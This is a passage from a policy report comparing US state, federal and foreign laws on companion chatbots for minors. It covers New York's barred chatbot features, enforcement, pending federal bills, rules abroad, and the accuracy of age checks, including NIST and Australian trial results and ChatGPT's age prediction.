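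Minors would keep the protections that SB 243 gives everyone, which are the crisis protocol and a notice whenever a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. The duty to determine users' ages also applies without a delay. So for six months, an operator may have to determine which users are children without having any extra duties to them under California's chatbot laws.

The gap is probably a drafting oversight, and it may not matter much in practice. Operators can keep the old safeguards voluntarily. New York's second law takes effect on the day the gap begins, and some operators may change their chatbots nationwide rather than run a separate version for one state.

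### New York's twelve barred features

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed S9051B on 28 October 2026. The law sets no time limits and gives parents no way to change its restrictions. Instead, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars operators from offering minors a chatbot that does any of the following:

1. suggests that it is human, alive or able to feel emotions
2. implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
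3. presents personal opinions or makes emotional appeals
4. flatters the user
5. raises the user's emotions unprompted
6. uses personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago
7. deceives minors about being a machine
8. simulates companionship in some other way that the attorney general has prohibited by regulation
9. promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse
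10. encourages secrecy, isolation or avoiding help
11. puts engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails
12. produces or facilitates sexually explicit material

The law covers any generative AI system that holds a conversation and adapts to what the user writes. Homework helpers and customer service bots are exempt only if they cannot discuss anything else, so ChatGPT is almost certainly covered.

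Some of the prohibitions would cover ordinary conversation. If a 16-year-old asks which of two opening sentences is better, the answer could count as a personal opinion, and "nice work" could count as flattery. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that it is "unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The wording is also stricter than California's because it applies to features that produce such replies "at any point" in an interaction, and an operator cannot defend itself by showing that it took reasonable measures.

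The memory rule could make a chatbot less safe. If a child mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday, the rule apparently bars the chatbot from using that information on Tuesday, because it concerns the child's mental health and comes from an earlier session. California makes an exception for information needed to keep a child safe, but New York does not. New York's 2025 law still requires operators to respond to signs of suicide, and the attorney general may have to explain how the two requirements apply together.

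However, S9051B targets the kind of warmth that made people more attached to chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Removing it might make minors less attached, though the trial is much weaker evidence that their health would improve.

The restrictions apply to each user until the operator has checked that the user is not a minor. While the attorney general prepares detailed rules, operators must use a reasonable method that guards against evasion, and they cannot simply accept a user's claim to be an adult. They must offer more than one method, including at least one that either does not rely on government identification or lets the user stay anonymous to the operator. They must delete the information collected for the check immediately afterwards, unless another law requires them to keep it.

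Business groups opposed the bill. CCIA's *Veto Request on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026), from a trade association of technology companies, called it an unworkable ban that ignored the state's 2025 law, and proposed protecting only children under 13. The objection about the 2025 law is weak, because the enacted text borrows a definition from that law and expressly leaves it in force. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* raised a more serious concern, warning that the bill would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools. S9051B does not exclude minors from chatbots, but an operator that cannot reliably suppress all twelve features has a strong incentive to exclude them itself. The Assembly still passed the bill unanimously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

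The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the official text, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) and *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026). *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) mentions an unnamed news report that gave 1 June 2027, and notes that the governor's approval memo might change the date. A delay is possible because New York governors sometimes sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will amend it later. If the January date stands, operators will have had about nine weeks to prepare.

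### Who can enforce the laws

In California, both families and public officials can sue, whereas New York relies on its attorney general for enforcement. S9051B originally allowed injured users to sue for punitive damages, according to Bot Mutiny, but the legislature removed that right before passing the bill. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025) is the source for the penalties under New York's 2025 law, and Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025) is the source for the damages under California's SB 243.

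| Law | Who can sue | What they can seek |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Users harmed by a violation | At least $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees |
| Adam's Law | Public prosecutors | Up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, or $15,000 for an intentional one |
| Adam's Law | Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents | Compensation for the harm, plus legal fees |
| New York, 2025 law | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
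| S9051B | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation, damages, and destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it |

Under Adam's Law, prosecutors probably pose the largest financial threat to an operator, because the penalty is multiplied by the number of children. An operator that negligently failed to apply the daily limit to 10,000 children could owe up to $50 million. A family would find it harder to win a large sum for the same failure, because it would have to show that the missing limit harmed the child and, if the harm was emotional, that the child suffered serious distress. The family might struggle to prove that the missing limit caused the harm, since research on chatbots has so far not shown that longer use is harmful. A claim about what the chatbot wrote would be easier to support, because the conversation would be evidence.

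Families can sue over failures in the crisis protocol, the parental defaults, the notices and the rules on the chatbot's behaviour, but not over a missing risk assessment or audit.

### What an operator has to know

Whether these protections apply to a particular teenager depends largely on what the law expects the operator to know about their age. For example, a user who has never given ChatGPT an age might ask for help with a tenth-grade biology test.

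Under an actual knowledge standard, as in SB 243, the operator can probably go on treating this user as an adult. Most tenth-graders are 15 or 16, but the user could be a parent or a teacher. The operator also has little reason to ask the user's age, because the answer might create a duty. An operator that collects no dates of birth can say that it knows of very few minors and so has to send break reminders to almost no one. This standard costs operators little and intrudes little on users' privacy, but it probably misses a lot of children.

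Most of the other states ask whether the operator has reason to know that a user is a minor, so an operator cannot safely ignore evidence it already holds. One mention of a biology test may not be enough, but months of messages about homework, a curfew and a sixteenth birthday probably would be. A cautious operator might therefore scan conversations and account data for signs that a user is a minor, which is a form of age inference. This involves analysing adults' messages too, and it still misses teenagers who reveal nothing about themselves.

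A duty to determine age closes that loophole, because the operator has to reach a conclusion about every user. Adults therefore have to go through the same check, and some will be wrongly judged to be minors and get a child's version of the product until they can prove their age.

California and New York both let operators skip the age check if they give everyone the restricted version, but the restrictions are very different. In California, adults would face a two-hour daily limit, which OpenAI is unlikely to want for people who use ChatGPT at work. In New York, they would get a chatbot without opinions, flattery or much personal memory. The operator of a homework tool might accept that, but a company selling virtual girlfriends would have to give up its product.

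An operator with a strict duty to check ages is still not responsible for every mistake. S9051B protects a "covered minor", defined as a user whom the operator actually knows to be under 18. If a 15-year-old passes a permitted age check as an adult and the operator has no other knowledge of their age, the operator can lawfully offer them every feature the law bars for minors. California has a similar weakness, because an operator that receives an age signal counts as knowing the user's age range. If a parent entered the wrong birth year when setting up the phone, the child may get the adult version of the chatbot.

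## What would Congress add, and what have other countries done?

Congress has not enacted a law on companion chatbots, but several bills are partway through the legislative process. The strictest, the GUARD Act, would ban AI companions for everyone under 18. The House has passed a much weaker bill, and a Senate committee has advanced two others that rely on parental consent and limits on memory. Abroad, Australia and China brought binding rules into force in 2026, and Italy has used ordinary data protection law against a companion app.

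### The GUARD Act

The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), a statement from the office of the bill's sponsor. The committee rewrote the bill before the vote, and some press accounts describe the older text. K-12 Dive, for example, reported fines of up to $100,000 and age checks for all chatbot users. The amended text, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), raises the maximum fine to $250,000 and requires age checks only for users of AI companions.

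Under that text, an AI companion is a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user in one of two ways. It may express lasting affection or respond to the user's emotional disclosures, or it may keep up a persistent character and present itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity. The part about characters clearly covers Character.AI, and the part about emotional disclosures might cover ChatGPT if it replies warmly to a 16-year-old who writes about a break-up every night. OpenAI could argue that sympathy isn't a simulated relationship, or make a version for minors that avoids such conversations. The bill exempts only chatbots that cannot talk about anything beyond a narrow purpose.

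The ban would start 180 days after enactment. On that day, operators would have to freeze every existing companion account until its owner proved they were an adult. New users would have to prove this when they signed up, and operators would have to repeat the check periodically. Operators could accept an identity document, or age information from a bank, app store or operating system that originally came from such a document. They could also use any other commercially reasonable method that establishes adulthood "with reasonable certainty", which might include facial age estimation. Typing in a date of birth would not be enough.

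The GUARD Act would not let parents approve a companion chatbot for their child, even a 17-year-old, whereas Adam's Law lets parents lengthen a child's hours.

An operator that failed to check ages, exclude minors or show the required notices could owe up to $250,000 per violation in a suit by the US attorney general. State attorneys general could only ask a court to order the operator to stop. The bill would also create two criminal offences, with fines of up to $250,000, for anyone who offers a chatbot knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct, or that it solicits, induces or coerces minors into suicide, self-harm or violence.

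The original bill would have punished operators whose chatbots encouraged suicide in users of any age, but the committee narrowed this second offence so that it no longer covers adults. Adults would get only notices, which every chatbot would have to show at the start of each conversation. The notices would say that the chatbot is an AI and does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. The bill doesn't require a crisis protocol, so any duty to refer a suicidal user to a helpline would still have to come from state law.

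### The House's KIDS Act

The House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Most of the bill concerns social media, games and privacy. Its chatbot rules, which the Congressional Record (2026) prints in full, take up about a page and protect only users under 17.

The bill would bar a chatbot from falsely telling these users that it is a licensed professional. The chatbot would have to disclose that it is an AI when a minor first uses it and whenever the minor asks, and give crisis line details whenever the minor brings up suicide. Operators would need policies on sexual exploitation, gambling and drugs, and would have to ensure that the chatbot advises a break after three hours of uninterrupted use. California's SB 243 has a similar break reminder, which the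 state has already decided to replace with time limits. Roll Call reported that the bill would require parental controls for chatbots, but the bill's chatbot title does not require them.

The duties apply if an operator knew or should have known that a user was a minor. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) expects courts to ask what "a reasonably diligent person would have learned". The bill says it does not require operators to collect age information that they do not already collect, but a cautious operator might check users' ages anyway. According to Roll Call, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said services would have to work out which users were teenagers to avoid liability.

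The most useful part of the bill may be its requirement that the National Institutes of Health follow minors for four years to evaluate the risks and benefits of chatbots for their mental health, including loneliness, self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The study would fill a gap, because existing trials are mostly on adults and last a few weeks, but its results would arrive long after most of the state laws had taken effect.

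### The bills from the Senate Commerce Committee

On 5 August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee advanced two bills on chatbots, one on online platforms and one that would commission a study of AI toys.

Unlike the GUARD Act, the CHATBOT Act would let parents decide whether their children can use chatbots. Ted Cruz, the Senate Commerce Committee's chairman and the bill's lead sponsor, explained in the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* that children would need a family account through which parents could oversee their activity, and that teenagers would need a parent's consent to open an account. Teenagers' accounts would start on the most protective settings. Operators would have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene material or facilitating suicidal thoughts. They would also have to refer a suicidal minor to crisis resources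 and, if the minor was connected to a family account, notify the parents. This is stricter than Adam's Law, which lets the operator choose between a parent and a helpline.

As introduced, the CHATBOT Act did not require operators to start collecting users' ages, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. A teenager who claimed to be 18 might therefore avoid the need for consent unless the operator had other evidence of their age.

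The other bill, the U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), would restrict what a chatbot can retain about minors and how it can draw them back. In the version that Senator Ed Markey brought to the committee, which then amended it further, a chatbot could use a minor's personal information only within the same session. A session would end 12 hours after the minor's last message or three days after it began, whichever came first. Parents could extend these periods, up to a total of 30 days. The minor could start a new session immediately and keep talking, so this is not a session limit in the sense of Adam's Law.

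Markey's version also bans advertising to minors, push notifications, unprompted messages, rewards for time spent, and typing bubbles, the moving dots that suggest a person is composing a reply. These rules target the product's pull more directly than a daily cap does, though none of the trials so far has tested them. The memory rule is harder to defend. Kirk and colleagues found that access to earlier conversations made little difference to attachment. The rule also appears to have the same flaw as New York's, because a chatbot could not use what a child said about suicidal thoughts in an earlier session when deciding how to reply.

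One of the bill's findings is that long conversations weaken a chatbot's safeguards. If that is right, it supports a session limit more than a limit on memory, but the bill doesn't include a session limit.

EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) notes that the committee removed a provision letting individuals sue. EPIC, a privacy group, still supports the bill.

### Would federal law override the states?

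The GUARD Act and the KIDS Act would both leave stronger state laws in place. The KIDS Act overrides a state law only where the two conflict, and it expressly allows states to give minors greater protection. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated the final text, called it "a floor, not the ceiling", according to Roll Call. An operator can obey both the KIDS Act's three-hour reminder and California's one-hour limit, so the California limit would survive. Claims under state product liability law, which the Raines' case relies on, would also survive.

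The GUARD Act preserves state laws that are "at least as protective" as its own rules, but it could still make some of them redundant. Adam's Law exempts operators from nearly all of its duties if they exclude minors, and the GUARD Act would force every companion app to exclude them. California's time limits would then matter mainly for general assistants, if those fell outside the federal definition.

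Separate legislation on AI in general may threaten the state laws more. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act* that House leaders expected the White House to support their compromise, possibly in exchange for later support of a law that would override state AI rules. President Trump's December 2025 executive order directed officials to propose such a law but to leave state protections for children in place, an exception that does not bind Congress.

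None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. The GUARD Act went onto the Senate's calendar in May, and the Commerce Committee's bills were ready for the floor in August. The KIDS Act faces open opposition in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* quotes Senator Marsha Blackburn calling part of it "toothless", and Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms* reports that Senate sponsors of a rival bill have declared the KIDS Act dead. They mainly object that the House dropped a duty on social media platforms to take reasonable care in their design, so the chatbot rules could fail because of a dispute about social media design. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, will have to start again.

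### China

China's rules go furthest in trying to protect adults. Five government departments issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and communication style to provide emotional care or companionship. They exempt work assistants, among other services, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. ChatGPT-style tools may therefore avoid coverage more easily than they would in Colorado or New York.

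China's final measures include specific duties on emotional dependency, addiction and the protection of minors (law firm Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*). Services may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, provoke extreme emotions or promote harmful habits, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026).

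The draft regulators published in December 2025 shows in more detail how they meant this to work, though the final wording may differ. It called for a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use, for adults as well as minors. For minors, Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, describes a dedicated mode with reminders and time limits. A guardian had to give express consent, and could then receive real-time safety alerts, read summaries of the child's use, set restrictions and block purchases. The operator had to be able to identify minors, switch them into this mode automatically and let users appeal mistakes.

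The draft's crisis rules went further than any of the American laws. If a user explicitly said they intended to kill themselves, the draft required a member of the operator's staff to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Minors had to supply such a contact when they registered. Users can ignore a referral, and staff intervention would have addressed that weakness.

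It would also be expensive. If one in a thousand users of a hypothetical app with 10 million users made such a statement in a given week, trained staff would need to enter 10,000 conversations. An operator might respond by setting a high threshold for intervention or ending risky conversations early. A user who knows that the app will call a relative may also stop mentioning suicide to it.

Singer and Sheehan (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, see the draft as a significant expansion of Chinese AI regulation, which had focused on controlling content. The final rules have been in force for less than five months, too short to judge their effects on users.

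### Australia and Britain

Australia restricts the content that companion chatbots may show children but does not bar children from using them. Its online safety codes, which the industry drafts and the eSafety Commissioner registers and enforces, have applied to AI companions since 9 March 2026. Operators whose chatbots can produce pornography or material that promotes suicide, self-harm or disordered eating must prevent children from seeing it. They can block the material for everyone or use age assurance to decide who may see it. A breach can lead to a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

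The codes are separate from Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s. Under the codes, a 14-year-old could still spend every evening with a chatbot that plays a devoted friend, as long as it avoids the forbidden subjects. In October 2025, before the codes took effect, the commissioner used existing powers to require four companion chatbot companies, including Character.AI, to explain how they were protecting children.

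Britain has been trying to fix a gap in its Online Safety Act 2023, which predates most companion apps. The Act covers chatbots that search the web, let users share content with one another or produce pornography, but a private conversation with a chatbot can fall outside it. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots and consult on restricting children's use of them. Extending the duties could also help adults, because encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain whatever the victim's age.

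### The European Union and Italy

On 26 November 2025 the European Parliament called for an EU-wide minimum age of 16 for social media, video-sharing platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent. The resolution passed by 483 votes to 92, with 86 abstentions. It is not binding, and only the European Commission can formally propose such a law. The EU's AI Act does bind operators, and IAPP reported that from 2 August 2026 it would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human.

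Italy acted much earlier, without a chatbot law. In February 2023 its data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority warned of risks to children and emotionally fragile people, and found that the app did not check ages, even when users said they were minors. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million, finding that the company had not identified a valid legal basis for using people's data, had not informed them adequately and still had flawed age checks.

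Data protection law let Italy move quickly, and it protects adults too. But it regulates how a company handles personal information, so an operator could fix its privacy notice and age check and keep offering adults a chatbot that encourages dependence.

### What the rules would mean for particular users

The table compares the approaches. Entries for bills describe what they would do if enacted.

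| Measure | What is forbidden to minors | Who must check age | Protection for adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act (bill) | AI companions, for under-18s | Operators of AI companions | Notices only |
| KIDS Act (bill) | False claims to be a licensed professional, for under-17s | No one, but operators must act on what they should have known | None in the chatbot rules |
| CHATBOT Act (bill) | Accounts without a parent's involvement | No one, as introduced | Aimed at minors |
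| Youth AI Privacy Act (bill) | Advertising, notifications and long-term memory | No one, but operators must act on what circumstances imply | Aimed at minors |
| China | Content that encourages unsafe behaviour or harmful habits | Operators, under the draft | Duties on dependency and addiction |
| Australia | Pornography and content promoting self-harm | Operators, unless they block the content for everyone | Little in these codes |
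| Britain (plans) | Undecided in February 2026 | Undecided in February 2026 | Duties on illegal content |
| European Parliament (call) | AI companions under 13, or under 16 without a parent's permission | Would depend on a future law | AI notice, under the AI Act |
| Italy's Replika case | Access that the company's own rules excluded | The operator | Data protection rights |

Suppose a 15-year-old has a chatbot that plays her boyfriend but never discusses sex or self-harm. The GUARD Act would end her access, even if her parents approved. The European Parliament would let her parents decide. Australia's codes would probably let her continue, and the KIDS Act would have the chatbot suggest a break after three hours of continuous use. Only the GUARD Act would do much about her attachment to the chatbot, but it relies entirely on the operator finding out that she is 15.

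An isolated man of 40 who talks to the same chatbot for six hours a day, knowing it is an AI, would get less help. Under the GUARD Act, he would have to prove his age and would then see a notice that the chatbot is an AI. Of these governments, only China's has given the operator a specific duty to address his dependence.

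## How is a user's age checked, and how often is the check wrong?

Most of the rules for minors work only if the operator knows roughly how old a user is. The operator can ask the user, check an identity document, estimate age from a face or infer it from behaviour. Checking documents is the most accurate method but requires the most from the user. Estimating age from faces or behaviour is easier for most users, but these methods often misclassify 17-year-olds as adults. OpenAI relies on behaviour to find minors who use ChatGPT as adults, and its public descriptions of the system don't include error rates.

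### Four ways to check an age

With self-declaration, the user enters an age or date of birth and the operator accepts it without checking. This requires no other data, but children who have a reason to lie can get past it. It still identifies children who tell the truth. For example, OpenAI automatically gives the teen version of ChatGPT to anyone who states an age between 13 and 17, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

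For document verification, the user photographs a passport, driving licence or similar document. Software reads the date of birth and compares the photo on the document with a selfie taken on the spot, which makes it harder to use somebody else's document. An outside company, Persona, does this for ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the document must show the user's full name, date of birth and face, though the user may cover any identity numbers. Persona deletes the images within seven days and does not pass them to OpenAI, but identity data can leak while a company holds it.

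The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *New report tests digital age checks in Australia* lists verification among the most accurate methods. Many verification failures probably involve adults who have no suitable document. Indigenous Australians, recent migrants and young people are less likely to have one, according to the Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D* (2025), which reports on tests funded by the Australian government.

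Facial age estimation needs only an image. The same trial describes four steps:

1. A camera captures the user's face.
2. A machine learning model analyses features such as skin texture and bone structure.
3. The software tells the operator whether the user seems to be above the required age.
4. The software deletes the image.

The model can estimate age from a face without identifying the person, and some companies run it entirely on the user's phone. But developers need many pictures of people with known birth dates to build it. Pictures of children are especially hard to collect because a parent has to consent. One company in the trial judged age from hand movements instead of faces.

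Age inference estimates a user's age from what the operator already knows about the account, such as when its owner is active. The user does not have to do anything, so an operator can run it on everyone, but a new account offers little evidence. A phone or app store can also pass on an age signal, but someone must first have established the user's age by one of these four methods.

### How to measure the errors

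The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "false positive" for a false acceptance, in which a minor is taken for an adult, and "false negative" for a false rejection, in which an adult is taken for a minor. It measures both separately for each age. For example, its false positive rate for 17-year-olds at a pass mark of 25 is the share of 17-year-olds whom an algorithm estimates to be at least 25.

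Companies often quote a different figure, the mean absolute error (MAE). This is the average gap between estimated and true age, ignoring whether the estimate was too high or too low:

MAE = (sum of |estimated age − true age| for everyone tested) ÷ (number of people tested)

Suppose an algorithm estimates a 15-year-old at 18, a 17-year-old at 16 and a 30-year-old at 28. The errors are three years, one year and two years, so the mean absolute error (MAE) is two years. Only the first error matters to an operator with an age gate at 18, because it lets a child in. Two algorithms with the same MAE can let in very different numbers of children, particularly if one tends to overestimate ages.

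Errors concentrate near the threshold because a small mistake is enough to put someone on the wrong side of it. If an estimate is two years too high, a 17-year-old passes as an adult, but a 12-year-old is still estimated to be 14. An operator can reduce false acceptances by adding a buffer, which means requiring an estimated age well above 18, but this also wrongly rejects more adults.

The table below shows the trade-off for a hypothetical algorithm with an MAE of about 2.4 years. It assumes that errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years and that estimates are as likely to be too high as too low.

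| True age | Wrong result with a pass mark of 18 | Pass mark of 21 | Pass mark of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2% accepted | 0.1% accepted | Almost none accepted |
| 15 | 16% accepted | 2% accepted | Under 0.1% accepted |
| 17 | 37% accepted | 9% accepted | 0.4% accepted |
| 19 | 37% rejected | 75% rejected | 98% rejected |
| 25 | 1% rejected | 9% rejected | 50% rejected |
| 30 | Under 0.1% rejected | 0.1% rejected | 5% rejected |

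Raising the pass mark from 18 to 21 stops about three quarters of the 17-year-olds who would have got through, but it also turns away three quarters of 19-year-olds. No pass mark avoids both errors, and only a more accurate algorithm or a second check can reduce both at once.

The usual remedy for a wrong age estimate is a second check. The Australian trial gives the example of a service that accepts anyone who seems to be 21 or over, refuses anyone who seems to be under 15, and asks everyone in between for further proof. Most adults who are wrongly rejected at first are then inconvenienced rather than permanently excluded. This mostly affects people in their late teens and early twenties, who will often still have to produce a document.

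### NIST's tests of facial age estimation

Developers send NIST their age-estimation software, and NIST runs it on photos of people whose ages it knows. It had 11.5 million of these photos in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *ROC set new highs in NIST biometrics testing for age estimation*. The photos come from US border, immigration and FBI sources, so they range from formal portraits to webcam pictures and mugshots.

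One of NIST's tests, Challenge 25, imitates a shop that asks anyone who looks under 25 to prove they are 18. The false positive rate is the share of minors whom the algorithm estimates to be at least 25. In May 2026 the lowest rate was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point, for an algorithm from Dermalog (Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*). When NIST first published results, in 2024, the rates for the six algorithms it had tested ranged from 4.7% to 35.3% (Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*).

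So the best software has improved a lot in two years, but 25 is a very cautious pass mark for a gate at 18. To get a rate as low as Dermalog's, an operator would have to send a large share of its young adult users for a second check. With a lower pass mark, it could expect to let in more minors.

Placing teenagers in a narrow age band is also difficult. In October 2024, an algorithm from Yoti had the lowest average error in NIST's test for ages 13 to 16, at 1.88 years. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reports a true positive rate of only 57% for that group, which seems to mean that the algorithm put little more than half of these teenagers in the right band. Newer algorithms may do better, but this result is a reason for caution about using facial age estimation to give 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds different versions of a chatbot.

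Error rates differ by sex. In the May 2026 results, an algorithm from Entrust wrongly judged 12.8% of males who were old enough to be too young, compared with 6.0% of females. These false negative rates were among the lowest of any algorithm, which suggests that an algorithm can do well overall and still be less accurate for one sex. The Australian trial found that some systems were instead less accurate for women and girls near the age thresholds. Which sex is disadvantaged therefore seems to depend on the product, so an operator would need figures for the one it intends to use.

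Poor photographs seem to reduce accuracy very little, at least for the best software. NIST's border photos are small, and many show a badly lit face or one turned away from the camera. Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation* reports that an algorithm from Idemia had an average error of 2.75 years on these photos and 2.76 years on photos from applications.

### The Australian trial

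The Age Assurance Technology Trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 companies. When the Australian Government released the full report, it called age assurance effective in protecting young people from unsuitable content (*Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*), but the detailed results for face-based age checks are much less reassuring.

Thirteen companies took part in the age estimation testing, which involved about 28,000 facial image tests, most of them on school students. The best systems had a mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap between estimated and actual age, of 1.3 to 1.5 years. Across all systems, the MAE was about 2.2 years for 16- and 17-year-olds and 2.4 years for people aged 18 to 20.

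The trial published errors by true age for gates at 13 and 16, but not for a gate at 18, the age in most of the American chatbot laws. These are its results at 16, from six companies' systems:

| True age | Number of tests | Wrongly accepted as 16 or over | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 1,438 | 25% | n/a |
| 13 | 1,245 | 38% | n/a |
| 14 | 1,329 | 59% | n/a |
| 15 | 374 | 73% | n/a |
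| 16 | 770 | n/a | 14% |
| 17 | 901 | n/a | 9% |
| 18 | 1,987 | n/a | 2% |
| 19 | 2,084 | n/a | 6% |
| 20 | 1,174 | n/a | 4% |
| 21 and over | 1,321 | n/a | 1% |

Almost three quarters of 15-year-olds passed as 16, and so did a quarter of the children under 13. These figures are too low, because the trial left out two other companies whose systems consistently performed badly at this age gate. The trial's text gives rejection rates of 8.5% and 2.6% for ages 16 and 17, which are lower than those in its table, and doesn't explain the difference.

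The systems passed 73% of 15-year-olds and failed 14% of 16-year-olds. If they had been as likely to guess too high as too low, those two shares would have been about equal. Most likely, the systems tended to guess that teenagers were older than they were. If so, an operator that set its buffer by assuming balanced errors, as the imaginary algorithm above does, would let in more minors than it expected.

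In the trial, whether a system was accurate enough for certification depended largely on how many people over the age limit it accepted. For the gate at 16, the trial found that systems were reliable for users aged about 19 and over. A system can meet that standard while letting in most 15-year-olds, so meeting it doesn't show that the gate keeps children out. For the gate at 18, most systems correctly accepted at least 92% of adults when the pass mark was an estimated age of 19, but this headline figure also leaves out the minors who got through.

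*Part A*, the main report of the Age Assurance Technology Trial, calls it a fundamental misunderstanding to expect facial estimation to enforce an exact age without a buffer. It acknowledges that a buffer will wrongly exclude some people, who then need another way to prove their age. The report takes no position on policy and does not clear any company's product for use.

The trial grouped people by skin tone using the Fitzpatrick scale, a dermatological classification from type 1 (lightest) to type 6 (darkest). The mean absolute error was 2.55 years for types 1 and 2, 2.60 for types 3 and 4, and 3.01 for types 5 and 6, making it 18% larger for the darkest group than for the lightest. According to the trial, this is because dark skin reflects less light, so the camera records less detail, and because training images have included too few dark-skinned people.

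The trial nevertheless found no significant evidence of unfairness. It applied a rule of thumb that US regulators use to spot employment discrimination, which allows a gap of up to 20%. The error for the group with the darkest skin was 11% above the average of the three groups, which is within the limit. This is a weak test of fairness for an age gate, because an average error does not show whether people were wrongly let in or wrongly kept out. Elsewhere the trial reports more false acceptances among people with darker skin, which would leave dark-skinned children with less protection.

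The Guardian analysed the age assurance trial's data and found the software less accurate for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. The trial had found no consistent evidence of worse results for Indigenous users, but by its own account its samples were too small to settle the question.

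### How ChatGPT infers age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT in January 2026. Its model uses the age of the account, the times of day the user is active, how they use ChatGPT over time and their stated age, according to *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026). The company's help page also lists the general topics the user talks about. If the model estimates that the user is under 18, OpenAI moves the account to the teen version, which restricts content such as graphic violence and romantic role play. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer version when it is not confident about a user's age or has incomplete information.

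Predictions can change, so an adult may lose the full version after months of using it. OpenAI then sends an email and a prompt to verify. The adult can appeal by giving Persona a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. The account keeps working in the meantime, and OpenAI stops predicting the user's age once Persona has confirmed it. OpenAI promises verification to adults who lose the full version because of a new prediction, but it is not available on every account, so some adults cannot exempt themselves in advance.

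The selfie is a second check, and it can also be wrong. If Persona estimates age from the face, it will be least reliable for users close to 18. The prediction model might classify a 19-year-old student as under 18 because she uses ChatGPT mainly for coursework. If she also looked too young to pass the selfie check, she would need a document.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* repeats the only error rate to have reached the press. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's system at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. The article puts ChatGPT's under-age users at about 100 million a week, so 12% of them would be 12 million. Fewer probably had adult access, since many minors give their real age and go straight to the teen version. The 12% figure may also describe an early version of the model, and it is hard to judge without a false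 rejection rate, because a system can reach any false acceptance rate if it flags enough adults as minors.

An outside test found no sign that the system worked. Between 25 August and 28 September 2026, testers for Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* used some accounts registered to 19-year-olds while behaving like much younger users. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports that the testers sent about 1,000 prompts over a week about starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. None of the accounts moved to the teen version. The testers then wrote repeatedly that they were 13, and ChatGPT replied by commenting on how people develop "at 13", but the accounts still counted as adult.

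The test found a striking failure, but it does not give an error rate. It used a limited number of accounts, all based in the San Francisco Bay Area, and a week may be too short for a model that relies partly on how people use ChatGPT over time. The testers may also have been online at different hours from real 13-year-olds. These limits do not explain why stating an age explicitly and repeatedly had no effect. OpenAI's default to the safer version when it is unsure of a user's age did not help either, which suggests that the model was confident these users were adults or that the default applies less widely than its description implies. In a state where the legal test is whether an operator has reason to know that a user is a minor, messages stating the user's age would be evidence against the operator.

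Age checks also mistake some adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults were placed in the teen version and were unhappy about giving up personal information to get out of it. Complaints like these don't show how often such false rejections happen.

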